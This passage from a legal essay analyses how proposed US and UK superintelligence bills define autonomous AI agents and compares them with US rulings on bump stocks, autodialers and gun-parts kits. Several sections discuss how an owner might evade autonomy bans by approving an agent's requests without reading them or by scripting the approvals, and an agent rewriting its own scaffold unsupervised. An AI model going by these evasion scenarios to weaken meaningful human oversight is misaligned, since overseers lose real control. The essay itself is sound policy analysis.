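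- **Skills** are capabilities that indicate a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development.

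The system must be able to exercise all four skills "independently". Under clause 5(4), it meets this test if it can exercise them while human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or while people only provide resources or access or carry out steps at the system's direction. The clause also covers any other human role too weak to amount to meaningful direction or control over the material steps.

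The careful drafting prevents two evasions that a looser definition of autonomy would allow. An owner who clicks "approve" at every step without reading has only a nominal role. A model without tools can still have a skill independently if it can direct a break-in while a person types the commands. The clause therefore covers many systems between a bare model and an agent. It also applies according to what the system can do, not how people use it. An owner who closely supervises the example agent would still possess a system with an independent capability if the agent could manage without supervision. This is awkward for the closely supervised modular systems that Aguirre prefers, because supervision alone would not exempt them.

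### Recklessness, facilitation and the supplier of a part

Clause 7 of the draft creates the main offence. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, or by acting "with reckless disregard" to the risk of doing either. The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment.

Facilitation has a very broad meaning. It includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, and an improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase over that system's own earlier capacity, rather than over the capacity of the world's most capable systems. Suppose the owner of the example agent gives it a command line and some hacking tools to test the security of their own network. The agent becomes much better at breaking into computers, as intended. On a literal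 reading, the owner has facilitated the development of superintelligence, even if the agent is still worse at hacking than commercial products.

Recklessness under clause 8 requires a substantial risk that the activity could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The person must also have failed to consider the risk properly, or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. A court would presume a substantial risk if the activity was materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill. The reasonable-person test would probably protect most hobbyists from a charge of recklessness, but the charge of intentional facilitation has no such test.

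Letting the agent improve itself is even riskier. Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in automated AI research and development, which includes designing or optimising "AI systems or their components" to a substantial extent with material autonomy. An agent has material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals or methods and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. An owner who leaves the example agent to rewrite its own scaffold overnight could be committing this offence, and the maximum penalty is again life imprisonment.

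The supplier of a part faces more legal risk under this draft than under either American bill. Under clause 22, anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. To use the defence, an individual must show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who publishes a scaffold or an open-weight model might easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because it is common knowledge that people build agents from such parts. The third may be close to impossible after an open release, since the publisher can no longer control how anyone uses the copies.

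However, the offences apply only to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, so a developer who trained and released a model entirely in California or China would commit no offence. If all three of the example agent's models came from abroad, the assembler might be the only person British prosecutors could charge.

### Laws that start from the compute threshold

Existing AI laws instead attach duties to models above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. The table compares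 these thresholds with the example agent's models. It also includes S.2938 and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| Law or bill | Status | Training threshold | Each model (3 × 10^25) | All three (9 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | 3 times over | 9 times over |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | 3.3 times under | 1.1 times under |
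| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | 3.3 times under | 1.1 times under |
| S.2938 | In committee | 10^26 | 3.3 times under | 1.1 times under |

Only the EU threshold is low enough to cover the component models, and its duties fall on the companies that provide them. The assembler takes on none of these duties, because European Commission guidance treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and a scaffold uses none. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but adding a scaffold doesn't increase that total.

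SB 1047 dealt with scaffolds directly. Its duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies of a covered model combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that such combinations did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is probably the clearest attempt so far to make a developer think about what other people will build. But the underlying model had to be above the threshold, so the bill did not cover a combination of three smaller models. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered.

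The compute laws avoid most of the interpretive problems in the three superintelligence bills. A developer usually knows how much computation a training run used and can tell before starting whether the law applies. But these laws have no way to deal with an agent that is dangerous because of how someone put it together.

### How good are the definitions?

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, set out requirements for legal definitions in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023). A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not need regulating given the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It should be precise enough that people can tell whether a given case is covered, and practicable enough that officials and courts can apply it without great effort. Schuett thought no existing definition of "artificial intelligence" met these requirements, and recommended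 that lawmakers instead define the particular techniques, uses and capabilities that create a risk. His approach therefore allows capability-based definitions in principle, but the three bills meet his requirements unevenly.

S.2938 is the least over-inclusive because a system must have all three characteristics, but this requirement also excludes some dangerous systems, such as an agent that is superhuman at hacking, fraud and persuasion but mediocre at most other work. The bill also doesn't specify how long a long stretch is, or whether the "human" is an average adult or a leading expert. Aguirre at least specifies top experts. This vagueness does little harm in a bill that only commissions studies, but it would be a serious defect if another legislature copied the wording into a criminal law.

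The Sanders–Casar definition of 3 September, by contrast, is too broad. It could cover systems that nobody regards as superintelligent, including passive ones, and it gives no measure of human performance "across a broad range of domains". People need to know what is banned when they could face 20 years in prison. The wording of 23 September is less over-inclusive but no easier to apply, because "most domains" requires a list of domains, and somebody has to decide whether bookkeeping and plumbing each count as one.

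Of the three definitions, the British one most closely describes the harm its bill is meant to prevent, so it should be neither too wide nor too narrow for a law on national security. It would also keep up with technical progress, since it does not depend on any design or benchmark. But it is the hardest to apply, because no examiner can safely test whether a system could render the armed forces ineffective. The answer also depends on the country's defences, so an unchanged system could become legal when the government improved its computer security.

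None of the three definitions specifies which scaffold an examiner should use to test a model, although GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the scaffold can affect the result.

### Acting before the harm

A lawyer could object that the British definition would be hard to enforce. Mondaq describes the bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes", and a ban on outcomes seems to apply only once the outcome has occurred. A prosecutor will struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could defeat the authorities until it has done so, and by then there may be no authorities left to prosecute.

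This objection is a little unfair to the definition's wording, which covers a system that "can" cause serious damage, and the law regularly bans things for what they could do. The objection is still strong as a point about evidence, and it applies equally to the part of the Sanders–Casar definition about disempowering humanity.

ControlAI responds with the precursor clauses, which cover skills such as hacking and fraud that examiners can test in a controlled setting long before a system threatens the state. The minister must prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, that stop developers from materially improving these skills. Breaking these rules is an offence even if no harm results. The minister can also suspend an activity that risks contributing to superintelligence. If a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, an emergency direction can require the developer or operator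 to stop for a renewable period of up to six months, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

This is a good answer for large developers, because a company that trains models has data to filter, staff who can run evaluations and an office that inspectors can visit. But it would rely almost entirely on the precursor rules and very little on the headline ban. Those rules also account for most of the over-inclusion, since "material improvement" has no minimum level. Setting one would help, for instance by exempting improvements that leave a system weaker than products already on general sale.

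The reply is much weaker for the example agent. The precautions the draft requires all concern data, training and the skills a model learns from them, although the minister could add rules for scaffolds. Eight chips are too few to stand out in a supplier's records, and a second-hand server bought from a private seller might not appear in any. An emergency direction is useful only if the government knows the agent exists. Clause 25 would let inspectors demand access to an AI system and test it, but not enter premises used wholly or mainly as a private dwelling.

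## Bump stocks and autodialers: how courts read a definition by function

Even if inspectors find the example agent, a court still has to decide whether it fits the definition. No judge has ruled on the definitions in the three bills, since none of the bills is law. But American courts have spent years interpreting two older statutes that define a regulated machine by how it operates or what it can do. One restricts machineguns and the other autodialers. In a dispute over each statute, the Supreme Court held that the equipment fell outside the definition, even though it did something close to what Congress wanted to prevent.

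### One function of the trigger

The Supreme Court decided *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) by interpreting a few words of the federal definition of a machinegun, which dates from 1934. The definition covers any weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be "readily" restored to shoot "automatically more than ...".

A semiautomatic rifle is not a machinegun, because it fires one shot each time the shooter engages the trigger. A bump stock is an accessory that uses the rifle's recoil to engage the trigger repeatedly while the shooter keeps one finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. According to the dissent, a rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with 700 to 950 for the army's M16 in automatic mode. A professional sport shooter can fire at most 180 with an ordinary semiautomatic rifle.

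For years the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) advised, on more than ten occasions, that bump stocks were legal. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people and wound over 500. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none passed. ATF then changed its reading of the existing definition of a machinegun. Its 2018 rule interpreted "single function of the trigger" as a single pull "and analogous motions", declared bump stocks to be machineguns, and told owners to destroy or surrender them within 90 days or risk prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no authority to impose one and that only legislation would work. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued.

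He won by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement of the trigger that fires the weapon. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to release and reset before every shot, so each shot is a separate function. Thomas thought it made no difference whether the shooter pulled or bumped the trigger, or had help doing so. The definition depends on how many shots follow each time the shooter engages the trigger, and with a bump stock only one does.

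Thomas added that the rifle would not fire "automatically" even if one function of the trigger were enough, because the shooter also has to keep up the right amount of forward pressure. Firing therefore takes a single function of the trigger "and then some". The government replied that a machinegun needs continuous pressure too, because the shooter has to hold the trigger down. Thomas answered that holding the trigger down makes the trigger function, while pushing on the front of the rifle is an additional input.

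Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had examined the wrong thing. She read "function of the trigger" as the one act by which the shooter starts the firing. She had good evidence that people understood the phrase this way in 1934. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed it to Congress, used it interchangeably with "a single pull of the trigger", and so did the committee reports. She also argued that a weapon can fire "automatically" even if it needs some human input. Manufacturers may require continuous pressure for safety, so that the weapon stops when the shooter lets go, and nobody thinks this makes it less automatic.

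Her last argument, about the law's purpose, was that courts presume Congress does not pass laws that people can easily evade, and that one manufacturer had advertised its stocks as the closest a buyer could legally get to fully automatic fire. Thomas replied that a law is not useless merely because it covers less than its purpose might suggest, and this one still covered every traditional machinegun. He wrote that Congress could have defined a machinegun by its rate of fire but had chosen a different test.

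Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but conceded much of the dissent's point. He had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he considered the text clear and noted that Congress could amend it. He suspected it might already have done so if ATF had kept to its earlier position.

The majority was enforcing a definition that specified how the weapon operates, so the ruling is less of a problem than it may first appear for a ban meant to cover agents assembled from capped models. On Thomas's own account, Congress could have defined the weapon by its rate of fire, and a rifle with a bump stock would presumably have met that definition. A capability-based definition likewise depends on what a system can do, so the assembler of the example agent could not escape it by showing that three models and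 a scaffold work differently from one large model.

A test based on results has its own difficulty. Thomas and Sotomayor both accepted that a skilled shooter can fire an unmodified rifle at a high rate through technique alone. A legislature that chose rate of fire as its test would therefore have to specify who is holding the rifle, much as an AI statute has to specify the scaffold in which an examiner tests a model.

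### What a phone could do with an app

The second statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls and texts to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial those numbers. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 or more per call. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021), as telephone technology changed, it became uncertain how the definition applied.

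The word "capacity" raises much the same question as a readiness clause. A new smartphone does not dial random numbers, but its owner can download an app that makes it do so. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, decided that a device's capacity includes what it could do with added software. Companies that call consumers challenged the order, and in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's account of which equipment the Act covers.

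The appeals court rejected the FCC's reading of the Act as unreasonable because of its consequences. If a phone is an autodialer because of software its owner could download, every smartphone is an autodialer. The FCC also held that the restrictions applied to any call from an autodialer, even when the caller did not use the automatic functions. Someone who got an acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted a party invitation could therefore be breaking federal law. The FCC's reading would have restricted hundreds of millions of ordinary people, when Congress had been concerned with hundreds of thousands of telemarketers.

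The judges thought that much depends on how much work it takes to turn a device into an autodialer, which could range from flipping a switch to rebuilding the device completely. They did not hold that only its present state matters. The FCC had accepted that a purely theoretical possibility of modifying a device was not enough, and it gave the rotary phone as an example of equipment that would need too much modification. But it offered callers little guidance about anything between a rotary phone and a smartphone.

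This is probably the closest precedent for scaffolds. Like an app, a scaffold can be free to download and quick to install, and it adds functions to something its owner may have obtained for another purpose. A publisher of an open-weight model prosecuted under a readiness clause would surely cite the case. The publisher could argue that if a free download is enough to make a model a banned agent, everyone who keeps a capable model on a computer possesses a banned agent, including people who only use it to translate letters.

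The publisher's argument would be weaker than the phone companies', because the 1991 Act has no readiness clause and the FCC tried to infer one from the word "capacity". If Congress writes "can easily be modified to exhibit", a court cannot ignore the words, though it can read "easily" strictly. Unlike the appeals court, the Supreme Court gave such wording effect in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about gun parts kits. The consequences would also be less absurd, since far fewer people keep powerful models at home than own a phone, though that could change as models of a given capability become smaller.

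The ruling does not help the assembler of the example agent, because the agent already has its scaffold and so resembles a phone on which the owner has installed the app.

The appeals court also suggested that a court could read the Act to restrict only calls for which the caller actually uses the autodialing functions. Even under a broad reading of "capacity," a phone owner who never dials random numbers would then never break the law. Nobody had asked the judges to adopt this reading, so they left it open. A legislature could similarly prohibit people from running an AI model as a banned agent while leaving the bare model legal. This would protect the person who translates letters, but regulators would lose the chance to act before anyone assembles the agent.

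### A definition that time overtook

Three years later, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition in another way in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Facebook texts users when somebody tries to log in to their account from a new device. It sent these alerts to Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account and who tried and failed to stop them. Facebook's equipment stored his number in a database and texted it automatically, but it did not use a random or sequential number generator.

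Duguid argued from the statute's grammar that the words about a number generator applied only to equipment that produces numbers, so equipment that stored them could qualify without one. The Supreme Court ruled that the words applied to storing as well. All nine justices agreed on the result. Sotomayor's opinion relied partly on the normal reading of such a sentence and partly on the harms that Congress had described. Random dialling can reach emergency lines, and sequential dialling can tie up all the lines of one business. Duguid's reading would have covered any equipment that stores and dials numbers, "including virtually all modern cell phones". The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) quotes Sotomayor's complaint that this would take "a chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had chosen "a scalpel".

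Duguid also warned that number generators were going out of use, so a definition that required one would soon cover almost nothing. The Court replied that this might be true, but that it could not rewrite the Act for modern technology. Shanor likewise calls number generators obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo complained that companies could now send people unwanted calls and texts around the clock, Rappler reported, and the ruling led to calls for a new law. Several states define autodialers in their own laws, and JD Supra notes that these definitions may not follow the ruling.

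Duguid's warning is a good argument for defining AI systems by capability. A statute that named today's techniques, such as a particular kind of network or way of connecting models, could become obsolete, as the number generator did. But the same opinion shows that a court may read a broad definition narrowly when it seems to cover things that ordinary people own.

Sotomayor wrote for the Court in Duguid's case and dissented in Cargill's. The narrow reading of the autodialer law fitted both its text and its purpose. She thought the narrow reading of the bump stock law defeated its purpose, but only two colleagues agreed with her. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that nearly every justice will worry about making ordinary conduct unlawful, while only a minority will be persuaded by the risk of evasion. The Sanders–Casar definition of 3 September arguably covers commercial chatbots,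 so it would raise the worry about ordinary conduct. S.2938's narrower definition is safer in this respect.

### Why doubt favours the defendant

Several doctrines lead American courts further towards narrow readings. The oldest is the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the person who faces punishment. The Supreme Court did not need the rule in Cargill's case because it found the definition clear. The appeals court below had applied it, since a majority of its judges thought the definition was at least ambiguous, and decided for Cargill.

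Although Cargill was suing the government and hadn't been charged with a crime, he could still benefit from lenity because the same definition determines who can go to prison. An AI developer could probably also invoke lenity to challenge an agency's broad interpretation before any prosecution. But the Supreme Court generally applies lenity only if serious doubt remains after a court has considered the law's text, context, history and purpose. Lenity also doesn't explain the phone cases, which concerned civil liability.

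A federal criminal statute is void for vagueness under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Judges will narrow a vague statute rather than strike it down if they can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), for instance, the Supreme Court limited a broad fraud offence to bribes and kickbacks.

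*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests which parts of an AI ban would be most open to challenge as too vague. The law in that case lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court struck the provision down as too vague, but accepted that a jury can apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. An assembled agent exists, so an expert can test it and describe the results to a jury. A readiness clause applied to a bare model is closer to the provision that failed, because the jury would have to imagine a typical assembler, the scaffold that this person would choose, and how well the combination would work. The clause would be easier to defend if the statute confined it to scaffolds already in public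 use, or limited the time and money that count as "easy".

### The end of deference to agencies

A legislature that foresees these problems might leave the details to an agency. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, two weeks after its decision on bump stocks. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's expert view, especially if that view has been consistent.

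The majority found the text clear, so ATF would have lost in any case. But ATF had also reversed a position of many years after a shock, and courts easily lose confidence in an agency that does that. The Federalist Society's *Cargill v. Garland* objects that the rule used only a new interpretation to, in effect, make criminals of Americans who had bought a legal product. An AI agency would be strongly tempted to do the same. If a free scaffold suddenly made a popular open-weight model far more capable, the agency's quickest response would be to announce that the old definition had always covered it.

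In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act does not bind trial judges hearing suits under it. A court can therefore reject FCC guidance that companies relied on. In a private lawsuit, a court might likewise reject a regulator's assurance to an AI developer that its system was legal.

Under Loper Bright, Congress can still avoid this problem by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term within stated limits. Congress could prohibit systems above a certain level of autonomy and direct the agency to choose the tests, the scaffolds and the passing scores. A court would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within its authority and acted reasonably. This seems by far the best way to keep a capability-based definition up to date. S.2938 would instead require Congress to approve any new definition of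 an "advanced" system. That protects developers from surprises like the bump stock rule, but Congress would have to act quickly, and it took no action on bump stocks in the years between the shooting and the ruling.

### An agent that waits for a click

Suppose the owner of the example agent tries to avoid a ban on autonomous systems by setting the agent to stop and ask for permission before each action. It asks 300 times in a working day, and the owner approves every request after about two seconds, without reading it. The agent has done a day's work with about ten minutes of human attention. Does it operate autonomously?

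The owner would rely on Thomas's second argument. Each click is a further human input, and the agent stops without it. The owner would argue that the work therefore requires an instruction "and then some", because the clicks are like the forward pressure that kept the bump stock outside the definition.

A court should not find this convincing. Thomas's reading of "automatically" depended on the words that followed, "by a single function of the trigger", which allow exactly one human action. He accepted that an ordinary semiautomatic rifle is automatic in a general sense, because it reloads itself. S.2938 has no counterpart to "single", so autonomy is a matter of degree, and 300 thoughtless clicks don't reduce it by much. Sotomayor's comparison therefore fits better, since the request for permission resembles a safety feature that stops the machine when the human lets go. Aguirre's wording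 is even less favourable to the owner, because it covers systems that act without significant human *oversight*, and a person who doesn't read the requests is hardly overseeing the system.

The owner can distinguish the bump stock cases by arguing that a person who receives an agent's request can refuse it, whereas a person who pushes a rifle forward is only helping it fire. Some judges may regard that power to refuse as real control even if the owner never uses it, particularly if the agent describes each step accurately and the owner would notice a dangerous one.

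Courts have disagreed about whether a system is an autodialer when a person's act triggers each call or text. Weeks after the 2018 appeals ruling, a federal court in Nevada held that a system was not an autodialer when employees clicked on each number they wanted to call, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018). In an earlier case, Yahoo's messaging service sent an automatic welcome text when one of its users messaged somebody's phone, and the judge thought a reasonable jury could find that an autodialer had sent it. LexBlog criticized this decision, arguing that every welcome text followed from an individual user's act.

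The two results can be reconciled by looking at what the people chose. The Nevada employees chose who would receive each call. Yahoo's users chose to send their own message, and the software then added one that they had not chosen. For agents, this suggests asking whether the human decided on the step itself or only did something that let the software take it. An owner who clicks without reading is closer to Yahoo's users.

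At the Supreme Court in 2021, Duguid argued that his broad definition excluded ordinary phones because they need a person to operate them. According to Troutman Pepper, Sotomayor answered that "all devices require some human intervention" and declined to draw a line between too much and too little. Benesch, another law firm, notes that she addressed this much-disputed issue only in a footnote. The Court could avoid drawing that line because the Act doesn't mention human intervention. A court applying a statute that uses the word "autonomously" would have to draw it, with little precedent to guide it.

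Under a definition with a readiness clause, though, it might not matter how carefully the owner reads the agent's requests for permission. If changing one setting removes them, the agent "can easily be modified" to work without them. Even the judges who protected smartphones treated flipping a switch as the clearest case of a small change. The owner could make the requests hard to remove, but someone with full control of the software can usually remove anything they add.

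An owner might also write a short program that clicks "approve" for them. This workaround should fail under any sensible reading. ATF has long classified devices that use a motor to work the trigger as machineguns, and an appeals court agreed in 2003. The shooter's only act in that case was to operate the switch that started the motor, much as the owner's only act here is to start the program that approves every request. Cargill did not dispute these classifications, though his lawyer suggested that some related devices would be harder cases.

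### Does the British wording close the gap?

ControlAI's draft for the British bill addresses routine approval much more directly than the American definitions do. Clause 5(4) disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement and depends on what the system could do without meaningful human control, so having a person click "approve" without thinking would not exempt a system.

In intermediate cases, an owner might read only one request in ten, or only those that involve spending more than £50, or might read everything attentively without understanding the code that the agent proposes to run. The clause covers the agent if it could manage equally well without the owner. But some agents will depend on the owner's occasional corrections to stop small mistakes from ruining a long task. An expert would then have to judge whether those corrections amount to meaningful direction of the material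 steps. The agent's records could help if they show how quickly the owner responded and how often the owner refused requests. The best evidence would come from running the agent on the same tasks with and without the owner.

Clause 14, on automated AI research, has weaker wording. It does not apply if a person approved the agent's goals and methods before each material stage, so an owner who clicks "approve" at each stage while the example agent rewrites its own scaffold could argue that a person did approve. A court might well decide, by analogy with clause 5(4), that "approved" means more than this, but it would be safer for the clause to say so.

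### British judges and American precedents

British courts may consider American decisions, but are not bound by them and have little need of them to interpret a British statute. British judges also give more weight to a law's purpose than the majority did in Cargill's case. The best example is *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2003. A 1990 Act regulated research on human embryos and defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilization. Scientists later developed a form of cloning that creates an embryo without fertilization, and a campaigner argued that the Act did not apply to these embryos. The judges unanimously held that it did, because Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilization only because it knew of no other way to create one.

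The US Supreme Court of recent years would be very unlikely to reach that result, given what it said in Duguid about updating a statute for new technology. A British court would probably be willing to apply a definition of an AI system to a design its drafters had not foreseen, including a group of small models that work together.

British judges presume that Parliament does not intend to punish people under doubtful language, which leads to results similar to the rule of lenity. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, also requires criminal offences to be clear enough for people to foresee what would break the law. But a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. It can only try to read the Act in a way that respects the Convention or declare the two incompatible, and a declaration leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it.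 Loper Bright has no real counterpart in Britain, because British courts never adopted a general rule of accepting a minister's interpretation of a statute.

These differences matter most when the owner is partly in control. If the owner clicks through requests without thinking, a British judge can rely on both the wording and the purpose of clause 5(4). If the owner reads one request in ten, the bill's purpose favours coverage, but the possible life sentence is a strong reason to resolve any doubt against coverage.

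## Gun parts kits: when unassembled parts count as the finished weapon

The parts of an assembled agent may be stored on a server for months before anyone connects them. A ban covers the unconnected parts only if it has a readiness clause, which extends it to things that can readily be made into the banned product, and a court interprets that clause broadly. American gun law has had such a clause since 1968, and the Supreme Court recently decided whether it can apply to kits that buyers turn into working guns at home.

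The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make, import or sell firearms to obtain licences, keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark their guns with serial numbers. It defines a firearm as any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition separately includes a weapon's "frame or receiver", the part that houses the firing mechanism.

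According to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), few people could practically make a gun at home in 1968, but 3D printing and stronger plastics later allowed companies to sell kits of parts. Some sellers maintained that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold it without a serial number or a background check. The guns buyers made from these kits, known as ghost guns, were very hard to trace. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, though part of that rise may be because police were paying more attention to them.

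In 2022 ATF, the agency behind the bump stock rule, issued a rule that interpreted the Act to cover kits that a person could readily complete, as well as unfinished frames and receivers. The rule excluded raw material until it was "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. ATF would judge "readily" by factors such as the time, skill and equipment a person would need.

### Why a kit can be a weapon

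Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the Act never covers a kit, however complete, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed those decisions by seven votes to two.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, tested the argument on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. The kit contained all the necessary parts for a pistol, and in an ATF trial someone who had never seen it finished it in 21 minutes. To be a firearm under the Act, the kit had to be a "weapon" and be readily convertible into something that fires.

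Gorsuch thought the kit was a weapon because "weapon" is an artefact noun, a name for a thing made for a purpose. Speakers often use such nouns for unfinished things when the purpose is obvious. A writer may ask a friend to read her "novel" when it is still a draft, and someone may say he bought a "table" that he hasn't assembled yet. The Act uses "weapon" this way too. It counts a starter gun, which normally fires only blanks, as a weapon, and its mention of ready conversion would be unnecessary if it covered only working guns.

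The majority also used the starter gun to decide what "readily" means. The Act names it as an example, so converting one must count as ready conversion. A person without special knowledge can do that in less than an hour. The kit took no more time or skill, so it qualified as well. Gorsuch admitted that the reasoning runs out at some point, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone keeps removing grains. Some kits are too incomplete or too difficult to finish to count as weapons.

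He did not have to say where that point lies, because the plaintiffs had challenged the whole rule and the government needed only to show that the Act covers at least some kits and some unfinished frames. In *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, Howe notes that the justices left room for later challenges over particular products.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a frame or receiver is the finished part, and that a kit without a working one cannot be a weapon. According to the case summary *Docket 23-852*, he noted that an earlier law had covered "any part or parts" of a gun and that Congress had deliberately narrowed it. He also worried that if an unfinished receiver counts as a receiver, the government might claim that an ordinary semiautomatic rifle contains an unfinished machinegun receiver, which would make millions of owners criminals. Gorsuch answered that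 the government had disclaimed this reading and that nothing in his opinion supported it. Justice Samuel Alito also dissented, but over the test for challenging a whole rule. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* observes that only Thomas disagreed with Gorsuch on the substance.

Thomas's worry applies more strongly to AI. Gun law has a few well-known categories, so the government could credibly promise to leave one of them alone. But a general-purpose model can be turned into a very large number of different systems in a few steps, and nobody can list in advance which ones a prosecutor might name.

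### Parts that also have a lawful use

An older case had the opposite outcome. Thompson/Center Arms sold a pistol with a kit of parts that buyers could use to make either a long rifle, which the National Firearms Act of 1934 does not restrict, or a short-barrelled one, which the Act taxed at $200. Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co* gives the question before the Supreme Court in 1992 as whether a company "makes" the short rifle by packaging the parts together. The company had paid the tax on one set and sued for a refund, arguing that it had never assembled the short rifle.

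Thompson/Center won by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for three of the five, accepted that a company can make a restricted gun without assembling it, if it packages parts that have no useful purpose except to become one. But these parts had an obvious lawful purpose, and the Act did not clearly address that situation. Although this was a tax dispute, breaking the Act was also a crime, so Souter applied the rule of lenity. Halbrook, who argued the case for the company, also gives lenity as the ground of the decision.

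The two cases are compatible. The 1968 Act expressly mentions ready conversion, and the "Buy Build Shoot" kit had one plausible use, which its name described. The 2025 majority saw no need for lenity because it thought the Act clearly covered some kits.

An open-weight model looks much more like the parts in Thompson/Center. Most people who download one want it to write, translate or program, and it is far from obvious that it could form part of a prohibited agent. Gorsuch's point about artefact nouns would therefore help a prosecutor very little, because it depends on everyone recognizing what the unfinished thing is for. A prosecutor would not need that point under a statute with the words "can easily be modified", but a judge who doubted how much those words covered could still turn to Souter's opinion.

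### The rule since 2022

It is hard to tell from the published counts whether the rule reduced the number of ghost guns. The tracing figures that the Supreme Court cited end in 2021, the year before the rule. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports another ATF count, of about 45,240 suspected home-made guns recovered from potential crime scenes from 2016 to 2021. A fall in later years would also be hard to interpret, because the counts depend on what police recover and report, some states have their own laws, and sellers spent much of the period unsure whether the rule would survive.

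The rule's future is still uncertain. The Trump administration decided to keep its definition of a frame or receiver, according to a Justice Department email quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. But on 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, the trial judge whose earlier decision the Supreme Court had reversed, held the rule unconstitutional. The Daily Record's *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had considered only whether ATF exceeded its powers under the Act. O'Connor's order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and only for some of the company's products. The rule still binds everyone else, as Clements (2026) points out in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*, and the government can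 appeal.

O'Connor relied on the right to bear arms, which has no obvious bearing on software, and on vagueness, which would transfer easily to an AI statute. He objected that the rule left the point at which metal or plastic becomes a firearm "to the subjective determination of the ATF". The factors have no fixed weights and the list is open-ended, so he thought the test came down to "guesswork and intuition" (quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*).

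Defense Distributed (2025) argued in a brief that the word "readily" requires a court to imagine an ordinary case of home manufacture without any real facts. The Supreme Court struck down the sentencing law in *Johnson* for much the same defect.

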